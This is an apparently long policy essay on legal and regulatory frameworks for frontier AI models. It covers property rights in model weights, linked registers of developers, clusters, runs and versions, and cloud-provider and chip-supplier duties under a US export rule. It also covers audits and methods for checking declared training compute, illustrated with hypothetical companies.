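A garage that repairs a car has to return it, and the owner can easily check that she has the right one. When the cloud company's licence for Tern expires, sending the file back would achieve nothing if the company kept another copy, so Alder's contract should require deletion instead. Some scholars would give companies that store data the duties of a bailee, someone who, like the garage, holds another person's goods. Newman and Smith resist this because a storage company can't tell from a file whether it is the customer's only copy or one of forty. When Alder returns the rented cluster to Basalt, copies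 of Tern may remain in the machines unless somebody wipes them.

When a company scraps an aircraft, the registry can close its entry. Basalt can end a cluster by disconnecting the network, without damaging any chips. A set of weights disappears only when someone deletes the last copy, and nobody can be certain which copy is the last. A finished run cannot be destroyed, but Alder could destroy the logs that prove it took place, so a law that uses runs as its unit should require developers to keep them.

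### Rights in intangible things

Property law does recognise some things that nobody can touch, such as the domain name of a company's website. A domain name can have only one holder at a time, and the holder listed in the registry decides where visitors go. Newman and Smith therefore regard tampering with the registry entry as a fairly easy case for conversion, and several American courts have agreed. The entry gives control because computers must use the registry system to find the website. Chips will run Tern without checking any registry, so removing Alder's name from a list would not by itself stop anyone from using the weights.

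Trade secret law fits unpublished weights better than most kinds of property law do. In the United States, information qualifies if it has value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Alder could sue someone who stole Tern's weights, or a buyer who had reason to know that they were stolen. It could not sue Cedar for independently training a model that was just as good. Because a stranger's liability depends on what they knew or should have known, the law can bind them without a public register, which would destroy the secret if it published too much.

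Copyright is more doubtful. American law requires a human author, but training software sets the weights by repeated correction. Alder could argue that its engineers shaped the result by choosing the data, the architecture and the training method. An opponent could answer that no engineer chose any of Heron's 500 billion numbers, and that the numbers are functional rather than expressive. The question is unsettled. Other people may also claim that a model contains their work. In November 2025 a Munich court held that a model's weights reproduced song lyrics it had memorised, while a London court held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy of its training pictures because the weights did not store the pictures.

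English law traditionally divides personal property into things in possession, such as cars, and things in action, such as debts, which the owner can enforce only by suing. Under the UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing, including a digital one, can be the object of property rights even if it belongs to neither group. The act contains no test for which things qualify. Judges usually start from Lord Wilberforce's 1965 description, which requires a property right to be definable, identifiable by third parties, capable of being taken over by them, and permanent or stable to some degree.

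The Law Commission, which drafted the reform, also stressed that one person's use of a thing should prevent others from using it in the same way at the same time. A bitcoin passes this test because its holder can't spend it twice. A stored copy of Tern is definable, identifiable and fairly stable, but any number of companies could run their own copies at once. A court might still recognise some narrower right, perhaps in a particular encrypted copy, but the act doesn't guarantee Alder one.

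American commercial law has a more specific test. Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which many states have adopted since its publication in 2022, covers "controllable electronic records". A person controls such a record if the record itself, or the system that contains it, gives that person:

- the power to enjoy substantially all of the record's benefit;
- the exclusive power to prevent others from doing so;
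- the exclusive power to transfer control to someone else;
- a way to show that he or she is the person with these powers.

An honest buyer who pays for the record, obtains control of it and has no notice of competing claims takes it free of those claims. Tern's weights meet the first condition for control and probably fail the next two. Alder's guards and passwords keep other people out for now, but nothing in the file stops another holder from running it. If Alder sends Fir a copy and keeps its own, both companies have the benefit of the weights and neither has exclusive control.

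Alder could create a digital token that represents Tern and satisfies all four conditions. But Newman and Smith point out that protecting a token does not by itself protect what it is supposed to represent. For example, Fir could own the token outright while an intruder ran the weights.

### Separating title from regulation

A legislature can set up a reporting register before it resolves any of this. Britain's vehicle registration certificate lists a car's registered keeper, who has to answer for it to the authorities, and carries a warning that it is not proof of ownership. If a leasing company owns the car, the police still know whom to contact. An aircraft gets its nationality from a country's register, and that nationality largely determines who supervises its safety. Lenders rely on a separate register, the Cape Town register, to protect their claims. People can match the two records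 by the aircraft's serial number.

A register of AI could likewise record who trained Tern, who holds copies and who can shut the service down. If Alder and Fir went to court over which of them owned the model, each would still have to guard the copies it held. Leaving ownership out of the register also makes mistakes less serious. A family can lose its house through an error in a land title, so a title registry has to examine documents and resolve disputes. If the wrong holder of Tern is listed in a reporting register, someone has to correct the entry, but nobody has lost any property. A bank that wanted to lend against Tern would need a separate record of its claim, though that record could use the same version number.

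For third parties to have duties about an object, the register must name a responsible company, and the third parties must be able to recognise the object or someone must notify them. A buyer of chips can read the serial numbers. A data-centre operator knows which machines it has connected and how long each customer uses them, so it can have duties about clusters and large runs without inspecting anyone's weights. A host can recognise an unaltered copy of a released version by its hash.

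Newman and Smith would not make someone liable for conversion just for receiving a file and passing it on, and regulators should observe the same limit. A regulator could fairly penalise a cloud company that kept running a stolen copy of Tern after officials had identified the file and the customer account. But if the customer had encrypted the file and nobody had warned the company, the company would have had no way to recognise it.

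## What can be required of cloud providers, buyers and auditors?

A legal duty on an outsider is fair only if it depends on things the outsider can see. Basalt can measure how much Alder uses its chips without opening the file called Tern. A business that buys access to Tern sees a web page or a programming interface. An auditor sees what Alder shares, which could be the training logs or just a folder of policies. The table matches possible duties to what each outsider can observe.

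| Outsider | What it can observe | What could trigger a duty | What it could have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Chips, and the data centre that orders them | A shipment | Examine the data centre's customer checks, and report what it sold |
| Cloud provider | Accounts, payments and chip-hours | A customer's use passing a set quantity, or a change in who uses the chips | Check identity and ownership, record use, refuse service on an official order |
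| Commercial buyer | A service name, and the version its seller states | A purchase or a suspension notice | Check the register, keep the version number, stop using a suspended model |
| Auditor | The records, staff and systems the developer opens | A date set by law | Test the developer's claims against its records, and report failures |

### The cloud provider as witness

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made a detailed early case for giving cloud companies a part in AI regulation. Under Executive Order 14110, then in force, the US government had begun to require these companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The paper proposed extending these requirements to domestic customers who use frontier-scale computing power. Its precedents include airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities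 and refuse boarding in certain cases, and banks, which do much the same for transactions.

A cloud provider could have four roles. It would secure the machines and the models on them, keep records of use, verify facts about customers and their work, and sometimes enforce the rules by cutting a customer off. Verification starts with a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the provider finds out who the customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do.

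Heim and colleagues think providers could probably do this with data they mostly have already. Bills and basic technical readings should let Basalt tell training from inference and estimate how many operations a job has used. Basalt would need access to Alder's code and data to tell what data Alder trained on or whether Alder ran a particular safety test. "Confidential computing", which hides a job from the owner of the machine, might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing their secrets, but it needs more research.

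A provider's duty should therefore start from something on its own invoices. At full speed, one of Basalt's chips performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour in 16-bit arithmetic, so nobody using that arithmetic can reach the American threshold on these chips with fewer than:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 28 million chip-hours

Alder's 50,000 chips pass this figure on the twenty-fourth day of Tern's training, well before the run reaches 10²⁶ operations. If Basalt had to report every customer that passed it, Basalt wouldn't have to estimate utilisation or decide what counts as training. The reports would also include large customers that only run models, but those customers could explain their use in a line or two.

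Classifying the work is less reliable. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange data constantly, while the load on a public service rises and falls through the day. But much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, which looks much like answering users. Heim and colleagues accept that providers still need classification methods that customers can't easily evade. A customer can also avoid reporting by dividing its work among providers. Tern took 120 million chip-hours, so if Alder had split the run evenly among five providers, each would have seen 24 million and reported nothing. If providers had to report at perhaps 5 million chip-hours, and one authority added up the reports, hiding a run this way would be much harder.

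The proposal is weakest where the developer owns the cloud, because the provider's records are then the developer's own reports. Some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a company that does. Heim and colleagues would cover them too, so that nobody could avoid the rules by calling the work internal, but that would not make the records independent. The best outside sources of evidence about such a company are its chip supplier and its electricity company.

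Regulators should also be more cautious about requiring enforcement than record-keeping. Basalt can tell whether Alder has given it a registration number, or whether an official has ordered it to stop. It is in no position to decide whether Tern is too dangerous to train, and if it sells its own models, it may gain from deciding that a competitor's model is too dangerous.

### Checking the customer's customers

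The US export rule of November 2026 already imposes such duties, though it is meant to keep computing power from restricted customers rather than to gather information about models. Suppose a chip supplier, Quartz, sells 2,000 H100s to Basalt for its data centre in Norway.

1. Quartz asks how Basalt screens its customers. According to National Law Review (2026), the rule expects suppliers to collect the data centre's KYC information and be able to show it to officials. It must cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls the customers, directly or indirectly.
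2. If Basalt won't or can't answer, its silence is a red flag, or warning sign. Unless Quartz resolves it before shipping, the rule presumes that Quartz knows of a prohibited use and therefore needs a licence.
3. If Quartz ships without a licence, it must give Basalt a notice. As another guide in National Law Review (2026) explains, the notice says that any later change to a restricted use needs official permission and that Basalt must follow the government's KYC guidance.
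4. Basalt then watches its own customers, because it needs fresh permission before restricted customers' access passes 12 million TPP.

"Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so Quartz cannot protect itself by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also remove any doubt by telling a company in writing that particular parties or transactions need a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these "is informed" notices.

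The ownership check is wider than the licensing test. Suppose a Singaporean company that is 15 per cent owned by a Chinese investor rents 1,000 of the chips. Its headquarters and ultimate parent are both in Singapore, so it appears to need no licence, but Basalt's records should still show the investor. The bureau wants this information so that companies cannot escape the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Holland & Knight think the rule may also count control, as well as ownership, when identifying the ultimate parent. If so, the company could need a licence if the investor had the right to appoint most of its board.

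The rule also covers a permitted customer that trains or helps to train models for a restricted company, or merely provides models to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If Birch rents 1,000 chips in Norway to fine-tune models for a Chinese client, Basalt's records will show a busy customer with no Chinese owners, and only Birch's contracts will reveal the client. The firm notes that operators may need to amend their customer agreements to learn such facts, and that customers may need to amend agreements with their own customers.

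Counting chips works poorly for the last of these cases. Suppose Alder serves Tern to the public from 5,000 of Basalt's Norwegian chips, with a total of 79 million TPP, and a Chinese company buys a tenth of the answers. Nobody has set aside chips for that company, because each question goes to whichever chips are free. Basalt is under the threshold if an official counts only the company's share of the work, 7.9 million TPP, but far over it if the official counts every chip that might answer the company's questions. A threshold in tokens or chip-hours would suit this kind of access better.

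Operators that were already serving restricted customers must have a licence by the February 2027 deadline, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that a pending application will not be enough. The transition clause applies to operators that provide a "significant" volume of computing power, but it does not define "significant". WilmerHale add that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

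A simpler duty in the same rule may be more useful to a register. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence because officials think diversion is more likely there. Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in the United States, but the supplier must then file a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Quartz has all of this on its order forms, and an official could use the reports to check what an operator says about its cluster.

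### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commerce Department may regulate remote computing at all. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that a company providing computing power through the cloud was not exporting anything, because it shipped no goods, software or technology to the user.

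Congress then considered changing the law, and the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li (2026), *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add a definition of "remote access" to the export-control statute. In June, a congressman from New York tried to attach similar text to a larger bill (the wording is in Lawler (2026), *Remote Access Security Act*). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the change, wrote that month that the bureau had "no authority to require a license" for this kind of access. The bureau had urged Congress to pass the bill, according to WilmerHale, but it has not become law.

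The bureau, acting without the statute, calls its rule a "logical extension of existing controls". The argument has some force, because export law has long let officials control hardware according to how the buyer will use it, and the regulations treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. On this view, the rule still controls chips, and rented access is merely the use that requires a licence.

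That reasoning is strongest when Quartz ships new chips to a data centre that it knows serves restricted customers. It is weaker when Basalt, a foreign company in this example, rents out chips it lawfully bought two years ago. The chips stay in place and in Basalt's possession, so the licence looks much more like permission to provide a service. WilmerHale conclude that it is unclear whether the statute supports every part of the rule.

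Since October 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. The bureau says in the new rule's preamble that these words always included the 50 per cent test for a data centre's main remote user. Holland & Knight quote the bureau as saying that companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

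Many companies had read the provision differently. National Law Review's article on the ownership checks mocks the claim as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster call the bureau's assertions about earlier data centres "significant but contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. "For an entity" can naturally describe a purchase someone makes on a Chinese company's behalf, but reading a 50 per cent test for rented computing into those three words is a stretch, particularly when the bureau had published advice suggesting otherwise and was asking for a new statute. A legislature that wants reports from cloud providers should name the service in the act and state the date from which the duty applies.

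### Buyers and the off-switch

Hadfield would also require commercial buyers to verify that a model is registered before using it. Their software might repeat the check with each request, or "call", it sends to the model. If officials suspended the registration, the next check would fail and customers would stop using the model, whether or not the developer cooperated. The registry proposal by McKernon and colleagues would simply bar third parties from using unregistered models. That ban can work with a single check at the time of purchase, but a buyer who checked only once might not hear about a later suspension.

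Repeatedly checking the register is technically easy but somewhat intrusive. Suppose a law firm called Hazel sends Heron 100,000 requests a day. If each request prompts a query to the register, officials learn how busy Hazel is and when its lawyers work. Checking once an hour cuts this to 24 queries a day, but a suspended model could then keep answering for up to an hour. Alternatively, Alder could collect a signed statement from the register each morning and attach it to its answers, so Hazel would not need to contact the register.

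Someone also has to decide what happens when the register breaks down. If the software refuses every call it cannot verify, a fault in one government office could stop a hospital's systems. Letting the last successful check remain valid for a day would avoid this, but it would also delay shutdowns by up to a day, so officials would need a way to override the delay in an emergency.

Most of this does not work for open weights. A company that runs Plover on its own machines makes no calls to Alder, and it can delete the check from its software. An honest company could still compare the file's hash with the register before installing it and stop using the model if it saw a suspension notice, but nobody could remotely stop a dishonest one.

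A ban on unregistered models is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because thousands of small ones will never need to register. When Hazel finds no entry for a model, it can't tell whether the model is too small for the law to cover or the developer has broken the law by not registering it. It would be unreasonable to expect Hazel to work out the training compute. The seller should have to give a registration number or state in writing that the model doesn't need one, and Hazel should be able to rely on that answer unless it has a clear reason to doubt it. Free downloads may have no seller to ask, so a small business that in good faith picks a model that appears exempt should face no penalty.

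Resellers complicate the check. Hazel may buy a legal research assistant that is built on Heron but whose own name appears in no register of models. The seller knows the assistant uses Heron, so it should do the check, give Hazel Heron's registration number, and stop serving Heron if officials suspend the model. If there are several resellers in the chain, each has to pass the number on.

Silent switching is harder to deal with, because a service can send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to Heron, or replace Heron without changing the displayed name. Checking at every call doesn't solve this, since the software can verify only the label the service supplies. A regulator could require the service to label each answer with a version number and keep a log, and could penalize false labels. An official could later compare a sample of answers with the registered version, allowing for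 testing errors. Hazel should only have to keep the labels it received.

These proposals can therefore stop a registered service from reaching businesses that obey the law, which would make up most of the market for a model like Tern. They do little to stop someone from running a stolen or public copy.

### Auditing a company and testing a model

Buyers mostly rely on the developer's description of a model. An auditor can ask to see the evidence, but what it learns depends on what the law requires it to assess. Checking whether Alder follows its own safety rules requires interviews, minutes and a sample of decisions, while checking whether Tern can help someone make a weapon requires access to the model and people who know how to test it.

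Illinois makes the company the subject of its audits. As National Law Review (2026) summarises the state's act, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party for annual audits from 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of becoming large. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would become large at the start of 2029 and would have until about the beginning of April to hire an auditor. The auditor must have shown expertise in frontier model safety and have no financial conflicts. The auditor must report on whether the company substantially complies with the act and how well its internal controls work.

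Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send both to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. A developer that fails to obtain an audit can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

Such an audit could find that Alder skipped a risk review its framework requires, or that the disclosure statement it must file in Illinois from 2027 is wrong. Alder could also pass by faithfully following a weak framework, since the audit measures compliance more than danger. The act covers model testing separately. A large developer's transparency report must describe how third-party evaluators took part in assessing the model's catastrophic risks, and its framework must cover the use of such evaluators.

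The two can support each other if the auditor picks a few released versions and follows each through the records. For Tern, the auditor would compare the training logs with the reported compute, the test results with the published summary, and the hash of the deployed file with the hash of the file the evaluators tested. A hash mismatch might be harmless, for example if Alder had compressed the weights, but Alder should be able to explain it. The summary of the Illinois act doesn't suggest that auditors must do this, so the state would have to require it.

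California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would make auditors enrol with a state agency before they carry out audits required by state law. People could report misconduct by enrolled auditors to the agency. The unit is a person or firm that assesses an AI system or model for someone else. The bill may therefore not cover an Illinois-style audit, which assesses a company's compliance, unless a court or agency interprets "assessment" broadly. Enrolment also wouldn't show that an auditor is competent or that an audited model is safe.

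Keeping auditors independent will be difficult under either approach. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor may earn a third of its income from Alder and hesitate to upset it. Requiring a new auditor every few years would help, as would letting the state choose the auditor from a list such as California's. But there may not be enough qualified auditors in 2028 for either remedy.

### Costs, secrets and honest mistakes

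To limit costs, a cloud provider could check a customer when it signs the contract, and again after a change of ownership or a suspicious payment, rather than before every job. US banking rules take a similar approach. Banks used to have to identify and verify the people behind a company each time it opened an account. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), guidance from the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit, now lets them limit these checks to the company's first account and to cases where they learn facts that cast doubt on what it told them.

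A regulator could also reserve thorough checks for large customers. Suppose a cloud provider called Basalt has 5,000 customers, 40 of whom rent more than 500 chips, and a full investigation of a customer's ownership costs $10,000. Investigating those 40 would cost $400,000, while investigating all 5,000 would cost $50 million. Heim and colleagues favour this kind of targeting.

However, targeting is riskier under the US rule if officials add up the access of all restricted customers. Twenty such customers with 40 H100s each would together exceed the threshold with 800 chips, though none would look important alone. For most small customers, a signed statement of where the parent company is headquartered should be enough, with random checks to discourage lying.

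These records cost money and expose customers. A chip supplier that sees Basalt's customer list learns who is buying computing power and roughly how much, and it may sell cloud services itself. An independent examiner could instead inspect the list and certify to Quartz that the checks are adequate, although officials would have to confirm that a certificate satisfies the rule. Basalt should report chip-hours directly to the authority and include no data from inside a customer's job. Auditors do need that data, so the law should require them to keep it confidential and bar them from related work for a competitor for some time afterwards. Redaction can protect confidential information in the published report, provided an official sees the full version and can object to cuts that only spare the developer embarrassment.

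The rules also differ in how they treat mistakes. Illinois protects statements that developers made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The US rule is harsher on a supplier whose customer will not answer, because it presumes the supplier's knowledge. Lawler's version of the Remote Access Security Act would go further. It covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", so carelessness might be enough to violate it.

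Suppose Birch rents 1,000 chips from Basalt, uses them for a Chinese parent company, and gives Basalt a false list of owners and forged papers. If Basalt compared the papers with the public company register, kept copies and found nothing odd, the penalty should fall on Birch. If Birch's rent arrived each month from a bank account in the parent's name, Basalt had a warning and should have asked about it. A reporting law can make this distinction workable by listing the required checks, protecting third parties who carry them out, and giving them a fixed time, perhaps 48 hours, to stop service once an official identifies the customer.

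## How could the records be linked, checked and kept current?

Quartz's sales reports, Basalt's chip-hour reports and Alder's filings about Tern would reach the authority separately. They would be of little use unless an official could tell that they concern the same machines and model. Land and aircraft registers use permanent numbers to link records. An AI register could do the same if every entry had a permanent number and cited the numbers of related entries.

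### One developer's entries

Suppose a state sets up such a register, and Alder trains Tern on Basalt's main site from 1 May to 8 August. After the release, the register contains these entries:

| Entry | Number | Who files it | Numbers it cites | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, the developer | C-101 | Alder | None, as it has no parent company | Name and registration status |
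| Basalt's main cluster | K-7 | Basalt | C-102, Basalt's own number | Nothing |
| Tern's training run | R-31 | Alder, with chip-hours from Basalt | C-101 and K-7 | Nothing |
| The Tern family | F-12 | Alder | C-101 | Name |
| Tern 1, the first released weights | V-55 | Alder | F-12, R-31 and the number of each holder | Name, release date, status and hash |

The numbers should mean nothing in themselves. If Tern's number began with "ALDER", it would mislead people as soon as Alder sold the model. Over the next year or so, the entries change as follows:

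| Event | Who files | What changes | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April: Alder plans the run | Alder, and Basalt confirms the booking | R-31 opens with the forecast compute and dates | Everything |
| 8 August: the run ends, and Alder releases Tern 1 in September | Alder files the final compute, Basalt the chip-hours | R-31 closes, F-12 and V-55 open | Compute, chip-hours and full test results |
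| November: Alder fine-tunes Tern for hospitals | Alder | V-56 opens and cites V-55 as its parent, with 10²⁴ operations added | Compute and training data |
| January: Alder licenses V-56's weights to Cedar | Alder before sending them, Cedar on receipt | Cedar's number joins the list of holders | The list of holders |
| March: Alder moves its service to Basalt's Norwegian site | Alder, and Basalt confirms that it has wiped the old machines | The storage record for both versions cites K-9 instead of K-7 | Both locations |
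| June: Alder withdraws Tern 1 | Alder | V-55's status becomes "withdrawn" | Details of any flaw that attackers could use |

The fine-tune added less than 1 per cent to Tern's compute, so it needs only a short entry, without its own run number. The move to Norway does not change R-31, because the training still took place at K-7. If Alder had moved halfway through training, R-31 would list both clusters, with the date of the move and the chip-hours at each.

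Suppose Alder withdrew Tern 1 because testers found that it gave dangerous advice. V-56 descends from Tern 1, and Cedar holds V-56, perhaps under a different product name. An official can follow those two links and warn Cedar the same day. V-55 should stay in the register after the withdrawal because deleting it would break the chain of links, and copies of the weights may still exist.

### Fewer fields, filed less often

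McKernon and colleagues would put nearly all the information about a model family into one entry. The entry would give the developer's legal name, tax number and emergency contact, and a unique name and market status for each version. It would also describe the model's size, training compute, data, architecture, purpose and openness, along with its test results and how the developer protects it and monitors it after release. Parameter counts and compute would have to be accurate to within 10 per cent, and the amount of data to within 5 per cent. The register would be confidential, apart from a public page where anyone could check whether a developer had registered a given model.

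The proposal deliberately requires little detail about hardware, because a list of data-centre addresses would help saboteurs and spies, and governments do lose data. A breach of the US personnel office in 2015 affected 22.1 million records. Developers would therefore report the total speed of the clusters they used and name any cloud provider. McKernon and colleagues also recommend, less firmly, reporting the number and type of chips. An official could not use these fields to compare Alder's compute figure with Basalt's invoices, because the fields don't show how long the chips ran. Separate linked entries can supply the running time without putting an address in the model's file. The model's entry cites K-7, and the authority can keep Basalt's entry for K-7 on another system that fewer people can read.

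The twice-yearly updates suit facts that rarely change, such as a model's architecture, but are too slow to track custody. If the update dates were 1 January and 1 July, Cedar could receive the weights on 10 January and not appear in the register for nearly six months. It would be better to report changes of holder, location and status when they happen, and use the two fixed dates to confirm everything else.

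### Does Tern's compute add up?

Suppose Alder reports that Tern took 1.73 × 10²⁶ operations. Four records kept by other companies can help check this claim. The table uses an assumed price of $1.80 to $2.20 per hour of chip time and an assumed power draw of 1.4 kilowatts, give or take 15 per cent, for each chip and its share of the servers and cooling.

| Record | Figure | Chip-hours it implies |
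|---|---|---|
| Basalt's usage log | 120 million chip-hours, accurate to 2 per cent | 118 to 122 million |
| Alder's payments to Basalt | $240 million | 109 to 133 million |
| The electricity meter | 168 million kilowatt-hours | 104 to 141 million |
| Quartz's sales reports | 50,000 chips, available for 2,400 hours | At most 120 million |

All four records are consistent with 120 million chip-hours. The sales reports set a ceiling on the chip-hours Basalt could have supplied. If Basalt had billed for 130 million chip-hours in those hundred days, it would have needed at least 54,167 chips, and an official could ask where the extra 4,167 came from.

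To convert chip-hours into operations, the official also needs the chips' utilisation. If it lay between 30 and 50 per cent, the limits are:

118 million × 3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶

122 million × 3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶

Alder's figure is well inside this range. If Alder had reported 9 × 10²⁵ to stay below the American threshold, its implied utilisation would have been about 21 per cent. That is possible on a badly run cluster, but Alder would have to explain why it paid $240 million for chips and used them so poorly. A report that understated the total by a fifth would pass this check. If an auditor could use the training logs to establish that utilisation was between 36 and 44 per cent, the range would narrow to between 1.5 and 1.9 × 10²⁶, and the auditor would catch the smaller understatement as well.

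This calculation combines the worst cases because a company with something to hide may push every figure in the same direction. For honest records, it is reasonable to assume, as statisticians often do, that separate errors partly cancel out.

### Checking what the chips did

None of these records shows that the chips were training a model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for finding evidence of training in a building's electricity use. The chips in an ordinary training run work in step, so the power they draw rises and falls with each batch. The method tracks this rhythm even when its pace drifts. On simulated data, with a meter that took at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that an operator had passed off as inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

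That result assumes the operator did nothing to disguise the run. The researchers also simulated eight ways of hiding one, and only one worked. At its strongest, it hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. Small training experiments suggested that a developer who hid a run this way would need 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get an equally good model. These results are promising, but a real data centre has other equipment on the same meter and may behave less regularly than a simulated one.

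*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a test on a real chip that compared recordings of the current flowing into it with recordings of jobs the operator had declared. The check worked when the reference set included every declared job. But it gave hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI similar scores if they were missing from the set, and its alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared non-AI work. The check can therefore show that a job is not on the operator's list, but it can't identify the job. That would still be useful to a register if operators declared their jobs, although a frontier run uses thousands of chips at once and a test on one chip doesn't show how well the check would work at that scale.

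Other methods remain proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a register of the jobs running in each data centre, which would let the operator account for enough chip-hours to rule out a large undeclared run. Inspectors could then repeat part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trusted. For Tern, Alder would hand over a checkpoint, the data that came next and the following checkpoint, and the inspectors would see whether training on that data led from one to the other. Suppose Alder had falsified the records for a tenth of Tern's 2,400 hours. If inspectors repeated 20 hours chosen at random, their chance of picking at least one false hour would be:

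1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

This would take a million chip-hours, or about $2 million. The inspectors would have to allow for small differences in the results, because large groups of chips don't always add numbers in the same order. Repeating declared work also can't reveal a run that Alder never declared, so the method depends on a full account of the chip-hours.

Recent papers on verifying a chip's location mainly offer designs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one in which a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less puts the chip within about 500 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow down the area. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away but cannot make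 the signal travel faster.

The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity, because someone who extracted the key could impersonate the chip from another machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes stronger physical protection for it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests starting with a software update from the manufacturer, a network of timing servers near the main data-centre hubs, and the identifiers that advanced chips already contain. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require some form of location check on exported chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

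### Who owns the chips?

A location check needs a list of chips to check. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows from the international system for inspecting nuclear sites and would start with unique identifiers and a registry of the most advanced chips, followed by a chain of custody and random audits. When Quartz sells chips to Basalt, both companies should have to confirm the transfer. Otherwise, Quartz could escape responsibility for missing chips by claiming it sold them to Basalt, even if Basalt never received them.

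A chip's entry would not show whether the chip was training Tern, forecasting the weather or in storage. Belfield would add usage reports, and cites a proposal for auditors to send challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an unreported run, though the auditor would not learn what it was computing. Inspectors would compare the reports with what they found on site.

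Owners may also leave chips out of the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden data centres in satellite images, including infrared ones, and in the records of companies that supply specialised components. An implausible declared use could also give officials good reason to visit, for example if a major AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

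### Adding divided work together

A developer can report all of its work honestly and still avoid a threshold by dividing that work between runs, sites or affiliates. The problem is in how the law adds up the divided work, so more accurate measurement won't solve it.

Suppose a law counts each run separately. Alder trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, ends the run, then starts another from the last checkpoint with 6 × 10²⁵ more. Neither run reaches 10²⁶, but the model has used 1.2 × 10²⁶. In a linked register, an official can start from the released version, trace its parent versions and runs back to the original random weights, and count each run once. The rule should add the compute from two pieces of work whenever weights pass from one to the other, wherever the work took place and whoever did it.

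Adding up all of a company's compute would be a mistake. If Alder ran 40 unrelated experiments of 3 × 10²⁴ operations each, the total would also be 1.2 × 10²⁶, but no model would be close to the threshold.

A cloud provider can't see where weights go, so its reports need a rule based on who controls the customer instead. Each company's entry should include its parent's number, and each large cloud account should include the customer's number. The authority could then add up the chip-hours of a whole corporate group, even if its members rented from different providers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that training spread over many small clusters will make inspections harder, which is another reason to set the reporting threshold for providers well below the size of a frontier run.

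If providers had to report customers that used 5 million chip-hours in a calendar quarter, Alder could use 4.9 million in late March and another 4.9 million in early April without being reported. Counting use over any 90 consecutive days would prevent this.

American banking law combines a fixed rule with a ban on deliberate avoidance. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and must add together those they know a customer has made on the same day. A bank doesn't have to add together deposits of $9,000 made on two different days, but the customer commits an offence if the purpose was to avoid the report. An AI law could use both methods, because regulators could enforce the fixed rule without proving motive, and the ban would cover schemes that the drafters hadn't thought of.

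As a partial alternative, McKernon and colleagues propose registering a model that passes any one of several thresholds, including 10²⁶ operations, 10¹⁴ tokens of training data and 10¹² active parameters. A developer that kept one number down might still exceed another. But McKernon and colleagues set the thresholds high enough to exclude every existing model, and Heron, with 20 trillion tokens and 500 billion parameters, is well below the token and parameter thresholds.

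### Who may change the definition?

Any of these numbers will become outdated. In the 1990s, US export rules defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

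A legislature can revise a definition with the most authority but usually takes the longest. An agency has more technical staff and can act sooner, but a US federal agency normally still has to publish a proposal, consider comments and wait another 30 to 60 days after issuing the final version. The process can take from several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Congress can shorten this by setting a deadline or waiving some of the steps.

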